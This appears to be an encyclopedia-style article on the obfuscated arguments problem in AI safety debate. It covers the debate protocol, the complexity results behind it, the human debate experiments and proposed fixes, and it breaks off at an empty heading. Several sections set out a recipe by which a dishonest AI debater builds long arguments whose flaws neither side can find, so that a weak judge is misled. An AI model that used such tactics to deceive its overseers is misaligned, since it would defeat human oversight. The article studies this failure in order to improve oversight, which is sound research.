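# The obfuscated arguments problem in AI safety debate

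## How debate is meant to work, and what it assumes

The obfuscated arguments problem is a weakness in debate, a proposed method for training and overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question and a weaker judge, in the simplest case a person, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

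Debate is meant to address a limit on human feedback. If a person can do a task, an AI system can learn it by imitation. If a person can't do the task but can recognise a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip, the system can learn from that person's ratings. For some tasks, people can't reliably rate the answers either, because an answer is too complicated to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to respond, and the second a chance to reply. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the judge can settle whatever is left.

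The board game Go gives some reason to think a weak judge could manage this. A novice who sees one move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, can't tell whether the move is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply, ask the first copy for its best reply to that, and continue until the game ends. The novice can then count the score knowing only the rules, without understanding why any move was strong.

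### A debate about a software change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate might go in software engineering. An AI system, Alice, writes a large pull request (a set of proposed code changes) and claims that the code is correct. A second system, Bob, reviews it and says that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input.

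Alice defends the function by tracing through it on that input. Each step of the trace is a subclaim, and if all of them are true, the function returns the right value. Bob challenges one step, a call to a library function (ready-made code that Alice's code relies on), saying that the library function does not behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production environment, the system on which the code will run, has a different version of the library from the one in the documentation. The dispute is now about which version is installed, and the judge can look that up without having read the pull request.

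In a recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob chooses one, and Alice splits that one again, until the judge can check what remains. The full set of subclaims under a claim forms an argument tree. Its width, q, is the number of subclaims at each step, and its depth, d, is the number of steps, so the tree has up to q^d leaves at the bottom. With ten subclaims per step and six steps, there are a million leaves, but the debaters mention at most sixty subclaims and the judge checks one leaf. The debaters produce branches as they need them, so nobody has to write out the whole tree in advance.

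Any computation can take this form. A record of T steps is correct if both halves are correct, and halving it repeatedly gives a tree of width 2 and depth log₂ T. A computation of a million steps needs about twenty rounds of halving.

For a check of one leaf to replace a check of a million, the debaters need an agreed rule for getting from the answers on the subclaims to the answer on the claim, and a person must be able to confirm that the rule fits. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call such a rule a one-step aggregator. The classic choice is AND, which makes the claim true if every subclaim is true. An argument that fails when any one of its subclaims is false is called a conjunctive argument. If Alice's top claim is false, at least one of her subclaims is false, and Bob picks a false one. At least one subclaim under that one is also false, so Bob can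 keep picking false claims until he reaches a leaf, where the judge finds Alice's error. If her top claim is true and she splits it honestly, every subclaim is true, so the last check goes her way whichever ones Bob picks.

### The 2018 argument

Irving and colleagues set out looser rules than this. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the hypothesis that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters and that self-play (training a system against copies of itself, as with AlphaZero) can find that strategy. They say that whether the hypothesis holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

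"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska. The judge cannot tell from this whether a better place exists, but Bob wants to win, so he will name one if it does. He suggests Bali. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument out of an enormous number of possible ones, and a debater who switches to another ("no, Hawaii!") forfeits. Because both debaters could have made their best argument at every turn, the outcome of this one line is evidence about all the lines they did not take.

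Irving and colleagues make the point precise using computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of the question, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed "yes" solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer, just as checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving it. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it runs for exponentially many steps. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is in PSPACE. P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each class is strictly larger than the one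 before, though nobody has proved it.

Now replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program H, which outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. A judge who answers a question q unaided computes H(q) and can handle only problems in P. If one AI system offers a solution x and the judge checks it, the answer to q is "yes" exactly when

∃x H(q, x) = 1,

that is, when there exists an x that the judge accepts. This is the form of a problem in NP. If Bob may reply, the condition becomes

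∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, there is an x such that for every reply y the judge still accepts. In the vacation question x is Alice's destination, y is any rival destination and H compares the two. The judge never works through "every y". If some y defeats x, a perfect Bob plays it, so the judge runs H once, on the x and the y that the debaters chose, and the result equals the truth value of the whole formula. Each further round adds a quantifier:

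∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

By a textbook theorem, one can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a formula of this shape, with polynomially many alternations and a polynomial-time H. Alice has an opening that lets her win whatever Bob says if the formula is true, and Bob has a winning answer to any opening if it is false. So under optimal play a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the number of bits of the debate that the judge must inspect to the order of log n, for nearly the same class of problems.

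Counting primes illustrates the theorem. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. To support this, she must say how many lie below 50 and how many lie from 50 to 99, and her two figures must add up to 26. She says 15 and 11. The second figure should be 10, so Bob disputes it. Alice then splits the 11 into 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99. The second figure should be 4, so Bob disputes that one. After at most seven halvings, Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and test whether that number is prime.

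Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that human supervision need not be the bottleneck. In principle, the limit could instead be the strength of the models and the ability to train them.

Their one experiment with AI debaters used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. One debater argued for the true digit and the other committed in advance to a false one. The judge recognised 59.4% of the images from six random pixels; when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9%. The figures for four pixels were 48.2% and 85.2%. This is decent evidence that honesty has an advantage under very strong play. But the debaters picked each pixel by running 10,000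 simulated continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment has little bearing on debaters who cannot find the winning move.

### The guarantees, and the judge as an oracle

Later theorists require a debate protocol (the rules of the game) to be complete and sound. It is complete if a debater defending a true claim can win whatever the opponent does, and sound if an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a false claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define both properties with probabilities. If the right answer is "yes", the honest debater must convince the judge with probability at least c, and if it is "no", a dishonest debater must succeed with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. Their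 definition also includes the debaters' time, the judge's time and the number of human judgements.

To count human judgements, theorists model them as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time with yes or no. The debaters and the judge can query the oracle but cannot work out its answers from its code. During training, a real person has to answer the judge's queries, while a debater relies on its own prediction of what a person would say, which takes no human time. A brute-force check of an argument tree takes q^d queries by the judge. Recursive debate is attractive because it can reduce this to one.

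The black box is also a reason to have two debaters. Complexity theorists have shown that one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that this result fails once the computation includes calls to a black box. They get around this by setting two provers against each other.

The basic model assumes that the oracle's answers are always correct. It therefore leaves out some worries that Irving and colleagues took seriously, such as that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already hold, or that a judge may be unable to follow a debate about unfamiliar mathematics. A protocol can satisfy completeness and soundness in the model and still fail with a bad judge. The obfuscated arguments problem, however, arises even when every answer from the judge is right.

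### What the honest debater has to know

Checking one leaf out of a million is enough only if Bob chooses the right path, which requires him to know which subclaim is false. In the software debate he knew, because he had noticed the mismatch in library versions. If he had seen the program crash but had no idea why, he would be certain that Alice's claim was false but would still have to guess which step of her trace to dispute. With ten steps and one error, he would have a 90% chance of picking a true step, which Alice could defend to the end.

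The 2018 examples assume that a debater can find the flaw in an argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. They discuss at length whether a judge who lacks the mathematics could follow the argument from there, but not how Alice found the mistake.

In the PSPACE theorem she finds it because Irving and colleagues allow the models unlimited computing power. The prime-counting debate shows how much computation debaters can need. For numbers of up to n bits, the debate takes about n rounds, but both debaters need exact counts of the primes in huge ranges, and the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. At 200 bits, the judge checks simple arithmetic over about 200 rounds, while the debaters need some 10^30 steps. Irving co-wrote two later papers that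 criticise the assumption of unlimited computing power. In the 2023 paper, he and his colleagues object that the honest debater may have to simulate exponentially many steps, and in the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call unbounded debaters "too-strong" an assumption.

Researchers did not expect real debaters to have unlimited computing power. According to *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on experiments with human debaters, researchers hoped that a trained model might compactly represent a problem that would be exponentially large if written out in steps a person can follow, and that in a debate it would unpack only the disputed parts. Irving and colleagues also wanted the debaters to be equally strong copies of one model, so that neither could tell lies too clever for the other to refute. Equal strength does not help when a flaw is too hard for either debater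 to find.

A dishonest debater with limited computing power can split a false claim into many subclaims, only a few of them false, so that neither debater can feasibly find the flaw even if both know there is one. The honest debater then does not know which subclaim to dispute, and the judge, who checks only a small part of the argument, cannot distinguish the argument from an honest one.

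## How an unfindable flaw is built, and why the judge cannot see it

Irving and others had warned several years before 2020 that debate could fail if good play was too hard for the debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano credit them with the general point, and add in their own report that a dishonest debater in an ordinary-language debate can often create this situation on purpose. They also give a recipe for doing so. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main way debate could fail to match the result of expanding the whole argument tree.

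### The recipe

Suppose Alice has to defend an answer that may be false. She looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely if her answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that she could use it to support her answer even if it is false. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it, defending each of these two claims by repeating the process.

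In the software debate, suppose the program crashes, so both debaters know it contains a bug. Alice claims that the first half of the code is correct, and that if the first half is correct, the whole program is. The second claim amounts to vouching for the second half. If there is one bug, one of her claims is false, but the bug is equally likely to be in either half, so Bob doesn't know which. If he disputes the first half, she splits it into two quarters and he faces the same choice again. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the similar example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but whoever wrote it probably doesn't know where they are either.

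Bob knows that Alice's answer is wrong, so he knows that either the subclaim is false or the answer does not follow from it. If the subclaim were 90% likely to be false, he would dispute it, and over ten levels of splitting he would stay on a false branch in about 35% of debates. Because the probability is only 50%, he has to guess at each level, and he guesses right ten times in a row in about 0.1% of debates.

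Alice benefits whether her subclaim is true or false. If it is true, she is defending a true claim on that branch. If it is false, she gains a false premise, from which a false conclusion can validly follow. After many repetitions, as Barnes and Christiano describe it, she is either defending something true or has so many false assumptions that she can easily support a false claim.

Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw is. If Alice had planted it deliberately, Bob would have a good chance of finding it, because the debaters are meant to be copies of the same model or close to it. Irving argues in a reply to a reader of the 2025 post that Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if the models are similar and he can see her thoughts or the context she is working from. But she can follow the recipe without hiding anything, because she only has to find relevant statements that she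 is unsure about herself, and a similar model will probably be unsure about them too.

### An example in logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can count the flaws exactly. Write P ⇒ Q for "if P, then Q". This statement is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false or Q is true.

Alice has to defend F, which is false. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

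(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

Together these imply F, which is false, so one of them must be false. If A is true, (2) leads from a true statement to a false one, so (2) is false. If A is false, (1) is false and (2) is true.

To defend (1), Alice picks another uncertain statement, B:

(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend (2), she picks a third, C:

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

In each pair, the second claim is that the first implies what she wants to prove. If both are true, she has proved it.

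Suppose A is true. Claims (1.1) and (1.2) are then both true because both end in A, but A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and (2.2) is true because it starts from that false statement. If C is false, (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one.

Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and both (2.1) and (2.2) end in it, so both are true. Exactly one of (1.1) and (1.2) is false, which is (1.1) if B is true and (1.2) if B is false.

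| | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

Every row has one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent, each row has a probability of 25%, so each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

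Alice can continue to any depth, because the same step works on any claim P. She picks an uncertain statement D and defends D ⇒ P and (D ⇒ P) ⇒ P. The first is equivalent to "P or not D", and the second to "P or D". If P is true, both are true, but if P is false, exactly one is false, and D determines which. So if Alice's original claim is false, exactly one claim at each level is false, however many times she splits. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves and twenty give 1,048,576, with only one false leaf in either case.

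Alice has much less work to do than Bob. A debate follows a single path, so over twenty levels she has to come up with only twenty uncertain statements. To reach the false leaf, Bob has to know whether each of those twenty is true. If he gets one wrong, he ends up disputing a true claim that has only true claims below it in the tree. His chance of guessing all twenty correctly is about one in a million. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise states that he can do no better than guess at random.

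The logic example would not convince anyone, though. Alice could let A be "it rained in Lima on 3 March 1871" and F be "this bridge is safe", and the tree would still have exactly one false leaf. But no honest debater would use the weather in Lima to argue that a bridge is safe, so the subclaim fails the recipe's requirement to sound honest. To make a convincing argument, Alice needs statements that are both relevant and uncertain, and those are harder to find.

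### Two arguments about RSA-2048

The subclaims are relevant in Barnes and Christiano's other simple example, which comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. No known algorithm recovers the primes efficiently, and RSA encryption depends on this being hard.

Showing that the number is composite, meaning not prime, is much easier. One method uses the fact that if x is prime and a is a smaller positive whole number, then a^(x−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by x. Take x = 15 and a = 2. Since 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, the number 15 cannot be prime. This calculation does not use the factors 3 and 5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of the example uses the Miller-Rabin test, a stronger test of the same kind.

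In the debate, the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). Bob is honest and says that it does. He runs a primality test T, finds that the number is composite, and offers a proof that the test can be trusted:

(1) Lemma L is true.

(2) If L is true, T is always correct when it identifies a number as composite.

Alice says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues:

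(1) None of the numbers below X is a prime factor.

(2) None of the numbers above X is one either.

She chooses X so that the debaters consider the two statements equally likely to be true. Bob can only reply that his own argument is good, so at least one of the statements must be wrong, but he doesn't know which. If he could reliably pick the wrong one, he could keep narrowing the range to the half that contains a factor, and about a thousand correct choices would factor RSA-2048.

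Alice can say the same about Bob's proof. She claims not to know whether the lemma is false or fails to show that T is reliable, but insists that one of his steps is wrong. If the debaters split both arguments further, each argument ends in small statements that one debater calls correct and the other calls only very likely correct.

Taken literally, Alice's first split lets Bob work out which statement to dispute, though later splits do not. RSA-2048 has two prime factors, one below its square root and one above. Statement (2) must therefore be false if X is smaller than the square root, and statement (1) must be false if X is larger. Alice can easily fix this by claiming only that there are no factors up to the square root, which is enough because every composite number has a prime factor in that range. Each split then leaves her with exactly one false half. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated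 Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, instead has her divide the whole range into many intervals, of which at most two contain a factor.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look very different. Bob may be able to convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, the failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none, but the failure to find a factor in one of Alice's intervals is very weak evidence that the interval contains none. Judges could learn to reject arguments like Alice's on sight. A reader of the 2020 report also asks why the judge could not check every step of Bob's proof, since only Alice's argument is too long for that.

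Barnes returned to the comparison in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She thinks the difference between the two cases, apart from length, is what the debaters understand. They have mathematical concepts that let them tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, so they would know which branch to follow if Bob's proof contained an error. They have no such understanding of the intervals.

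This defence works only if the judge can see that one task is easier than the other. Barnes and Christiano think that in many practical cases the judge can't. They point out that people believed some incorrect proofs for years. Anyone who argued during those years that a mistake would already have been found would have been wrong.

### What the judge sees

In one debate, Alice uses an obfuscated argument to defend a false claim. Bob knows the claim is false but can't locate the error. The most he can honestly say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that, with so many steps, one of them probably is. In a second debate, Alice's claim is true and so is every step of her argument. But the argument is long and depends on all its steps, so a few errors would be enough to invalidate it, and nobody could find them by searching at random. Bob is now the dishonest debater, but he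 makes the same objection as before.

Either way, the judge has a complicated argument to assess. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high. Checking a step helps very little, because the step will be correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one. Suppose the judge considers the two cases equally likely and checks one random leaf out of 1,024, knowing that an obfuscated argument would have one false leaf. If the leaf is true, the judge's confidence that Alice is honest rises from 50% to 50.02%. The number of checks needed to tell the cases apart grows with the size of the tree.

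An honest Alice could break the tie by persuading the judge that if her argument had a flaw, Bob could demonstrate it. His failure to do so would then count against him. Barnes and Christiano list three reasons why she might not be able to persuade the judge of this. Bob may be unable to find a flaw even if there is one. He may be able to find it, but Alice may not know that he can. Or she may know it for a reason she can't get across in a debate, such as an intuition built up from many similar cases.

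A judge can still avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. That keeps the debate sound but makes it incomplete, because an honest debater loses whenever the only argument for a true claim is long and fragile. The 2020 report asks how to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Barnes writes in 2025 that she had always thought of the problem as one of completeness, and never meant to deny that a judge could get soundness by ignoring anything suspicious. The newest work still has this limitation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their 2026 protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones if the arguments are too sensitive to small errors in their subclaims, and it rejects both.

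The practical question is how many honest arguments the judge would have to throw out along with the obfuscated ones. The number would be very small if obfuscated arguments had a recognisable feature that honest ones lacked.

### Possible giveaways

An obfuscated argument has to be long, or the judge could check all of it, and it has to depend on nearly every step, or one false leaf would not matter. Barnes and Christiano argue that honest arguments often have the same features. When they wrote out part of an honest argument about a physics problem, they had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. A judge who distrusted every long argument that depends on nearly all its steps would therefore reject many correct answers along with the false ones.

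The judge could perhaps also check whether a debater's argument reflects how the debater reached its answer, but honest debaters can fail this check too. Alice fails it because she picked her subclaims for being uncertain and did not reach her answer through them. But an experienced doctor may also recognise a disease at a glance and then have to justify the diagnosis to a layperson test by test. Barnes and Christiano make the general point that experts use shortcuts and concepts they trust from experience. In a debate, the expert has to justify each shortcut to the judge or lay out the whole argument without it, and either way the result is longer than the original reasoning and structured differently.

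A reader of the 2020 report proposed that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that Bob's grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend. After solving many physics problems, for example, he might feel that one approach is messier than another. That feeling could be reliable, but he can't break it down into steps for the judge, and debate is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Even if every expert finds the argument suspicious, it can still succeed as long as none of them can explain their suspicion to the judge.

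Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already considered a debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, as a defence against stalling and manipulation, but warned that it may sometimes be harder to judge than the original question. The RSA example is probably a favourable case for this kind of debate, because factoring is well known to be hard and Bob can explain that in a sentence.

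*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a more active test, in which Bob checks whether Alice could know what she claims to know. In the factoring debate, Alice says she can tell that certain intervals contain no factor. Bob picks two primes, multiplies them, and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. Because he chose the factors, he can prove the copy wrong if it says that an interval containing one of them has none. A problem for which Bob secretly holds the solution is called a trapdoor instance.

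The test requires that Bob can make such problems and that Alice can't distinguish them from the real one, but neither is guaranteed. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a function whose input nobody can feasibly work out from its output. Suppose the problem is to find an input that produces a particular fixed output. Bob can't prepare a solved instance, because finding a solution is as hard as the problem he wants to test Alice on. If the problem allowed any output as the target, he could choose an input first, hash it, and use the result as the target.

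A reader raised a simpler objection, asking why the fresh copy of Alice couldn't just answer "I don't know". Under the proposed rules, Bob would then have to return to the original argument and pick a step to dispute, which he had already been unable to do. The reply was that Alice's "I don't know" would count as evidence against her only if one could show that the planted problem and the real one were similarly difficult. The researchers did not know how to state that assumption in a useful form, and they did not claim that the protocol worked.

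These tests all use proxies for the feature that separates the two kinds of argument, which is whether the debaters could find a flaw if there was one. One of the main hopes for solving the problem, according to Barnes, is a protocol that could detect this directly. It would let the judge trust long and fragile arguments whose structure matches the debaters' own understanding closely enough that they would notice an error.

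### Stalling arguments

A refutation can also fail because it takes too long to give. Kovařík and Carey studied this in 2019 with a simple mathematical model. In their model, the world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. Both debaters can see every feature, and they take turns revealing one at a time. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, but will consider only N features from each side.

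Suppose the question is the value of a function f of the first K features, and the true value is 1. Bob says 1 and Alice says 0. Kovařík and Carey make the question harder by multiplying f by a stalling function S(x, y) of two further features, x and y. S is 0 if x is exactly 1 and y is not, and 1 otherwise. They call x = 1 an "unlikely problem" and y = 1 an equally unlikely fix.

Before the debate, S makes no difference to the judge's estimate, because x is so unlikely to be exactly 1. But suppose x and y are both actually 1. When Alice reveals x, the judge's estimate falls to 0, since it is very unlikely that the fix is also in place. Bob then has to use his turn to reveal y and restore the estimate. In a stronger version, the problem needs k separate fixes, so Bob needs k turns to answer a single statement from Alice. If she has enough such statements, the judge runs out of patience before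 Bob has answered them all and goes with a first impression that may be wrong. Similarly, a critic can allege in one sentence that a study's sample was biased, and the scientist who ran it may need half an hour to show that it wasn't.

Bob's difficulty here differs from the one he faces with an obfuscated argument, because he knows every fix and would win if he had more time. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the answer depends on at most N features, a debate with N turns per side favours the truth, because the honest debater can reveal everything relevant without help. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Their example is the question of whether K features all equal 1. If they do, the honest debater has to reveal all K, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any.

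Recursive debate should help with stalling. Kovařík and Carey's basic model lets debaters reveal only single features, but they expect debates to be more efficient when debaters can also make high-level claims that an opponent may challenge. Bob could then claim that all k fixes are in place, and Alice would have to name one that isn't. The judge would check that fix and find that Bob was right. But neither a longer debate nor a recursive one helps Bob against an obfuscated argument, because he has no refutation to give. Each extra round only gives him another pair of claims to guess between.

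### Whether the recipe works for any claim

Barnes has become less certain that the recipe works for arbitrary propositions. In 2025 she wrote that it was "definitely plausible" to her that it does not, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives one reason. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, which could be in any of a huge number of intervals, but it may be hard for other questions, and the debaters may be able to tell that it is. The commenter suggests trying to build an obfuscated argument about the correctness of a primality test, to see whether there is an obstacle.

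The same comment discusses a model that has learned to translate a language purely from text in that language. The model may have no argument for its translations that a person could follow, which makes this a bad case for debate. A false account of a sentence's meaning might still contradict itself fairly soon.

In reply, one of the researchers suggests that weaker forms of obfuscation are common. When the task is to find the best example of something, Alice can offer the best one she has found so far, knowing that she could probably find a better one with more work. In most such cases Bob can win if given more computing power, so one could check whether the answer changes depending on which debater has more. This check doesn't work for factoring, because there is nothing useful between having no factor and having one. To rule out strong obfuscation, one would have to show that gaps this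 wide occur only in problems with additional structure that a debate protocol can exploit.

The danger of the recipe therefore depends on how often Alice can find relevant, honest-sounding subclaims that leave Bob with close to even odds. If the odds are 90 to 10 in Bob's favor at each level, he has a reasonable chance of following the error to the bottom of a ten-level tree. Barnes and Christiano took the problem seriously in 2020 because, as far as they could tell, they could build indistinguishable arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

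## The human debates in which the problem was found

Those physics questions came from experiments in which people played every part. *Writeup*, a February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first six months of this work at OpenAI. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has an incentive to give lazy and wrong ones. The team looked for debate rules that would remove this incentive. Rules that work on human experts might also work on AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but if no rules work on human experts, supervising such systems will probably be hard too.

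Two people who understood a physics problem stood in for the AI debaters. Bob defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while Alice defended a clearly worse answer. The judge did not understand the problem.

Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, a collection of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could find a compelling explanation of why.

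At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read the transcripts. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing, or only a single explanation, but the workers rushed. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable, so careless judging could not be the whole explanation. The team then set a stricter target, which required judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, and a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown that.

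The later experiments again used judges recruited online, whom Barnes and Christiano screened with two tests. Candidates had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly. They also had to get at least one question wrong on a quiz of physics problems much easier than the ones in the debates, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. A separate person, the question-definer, decided what a puzzle's wording meant without seeing the debate.

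In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an advertisement for people to try to break the debate rules. She wanted opponents "very good at argumentation and deception" who believed that a dishonest strategy should win, and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to assess the final round. If the rules withstood these attacks, she planned to bring in more attackers or offer prizes for winning dishonestly.

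### Failures that new rules could address

In the free-text debates, Alice could avoid committing to an answer. In one debate about melting ice, Bob asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. Alice didn't want to answer, so she asked what he meant by varying density and added a question of her own. Barnes said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that a judge with perfect reading comprehension might do no better. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't know the subject can't tell which accusation to pursue.

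The debates were given a fixed structure to counter evasion. In the version Barnes and colleagues describe, both debaters write at the same time. Each supports a position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, and then lists objections to the other's argument. The opponent concedes or challenges each objection, one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, and so can look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing the two cases against each other. Writing simultaneously also stopped Alice from imposing a misleading breakdown of the problem and leaving Bob only to attack it.

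Structured debate let Alice use a different trick, making several claims that were all true but together suggested something false. Bob had to pick one claim to dispute, and none of them was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in that round. Bob can choose that question and explain why Alice's claims don't support her answer. Barnes and Christiano also had judges compare two answers to a question instead of deciding whether statements were true, because some statements, such as "the King of France is bald", have no clear truth value.

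Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She claims that three of them are up to 5 and that two are between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second claim, she counts 5 and 7 as between 5 and 10. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says "between" excludes 5. The judge sees only the part under dispute, where the meaning she gives "between" sounds reasonable.

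The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a tub. Alice argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which displaces more water than before, or the ice and its air together, which do not. The tub overflows only if the total displacement rises. Bob could try to explain this in 250 characters, but that did not work reliably.

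The team's solution was cross-examination. If Alice is an AI debater, a copy of her can be saved when she makes a statement, and Bob can later ask that copy what she meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it can't choose the meaning that helps Alice there. If it answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, Bob disputes the step from the iceberg sinking to the overflow. If it answers that the phrase includes the air, he disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks, since the air escapes. If several copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.

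The human debaters could not save copies of themselves, so they had to approximate this. They told each other in advance how they would answer questions about their terms, and if an answer came as a surprise, they replayed the debate from the point where the term first appeared. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered for Alice.

The rules also had to specify who chooses the next branch. If a random debater chooses each time, Alice can keep returning to the same question whenever it is her turn, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. Forcing draws is enough for her, because a method that keeps producing them is useless. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose a branch. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither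 is, the debate ends. As Barnes explained to Filan, Bob can give up points several times if he knows where Alice's mistake is, because he regains them when he reaches it. Alice never finds a mistake in a sound argument, so she never regains hers.

Probabilities needed special treatment too. Suppose Bob correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true and Alice says 99.99%. Alice looks more accurate the 98% of the time that the claim is true, so training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule fixes this by giving debaters the best average score for reporting their real probability. Under a logarithmic rule, each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Alice then beats Bob by 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses to him by 5.3 points when it is false, so on average she scores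 about 0.09 points less than he does.

One more rule covers claims that depend on each other. Alice may argue that if A and B are both true, Bob's answer must be wrong. Bob is sure of his answer for other reasons, so he knows that A or B is false, but he doesn't know which. If he gives each a 50% chance, the judge may multiply the two and conclude there is a 25% chance that both are true, when Bob thinks there is none. Barnes and Christiano therefore have the debaters condition each probability on the earlier claims. Bob can say that A is 50% likely, and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

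### Why obfuscation survives these rules

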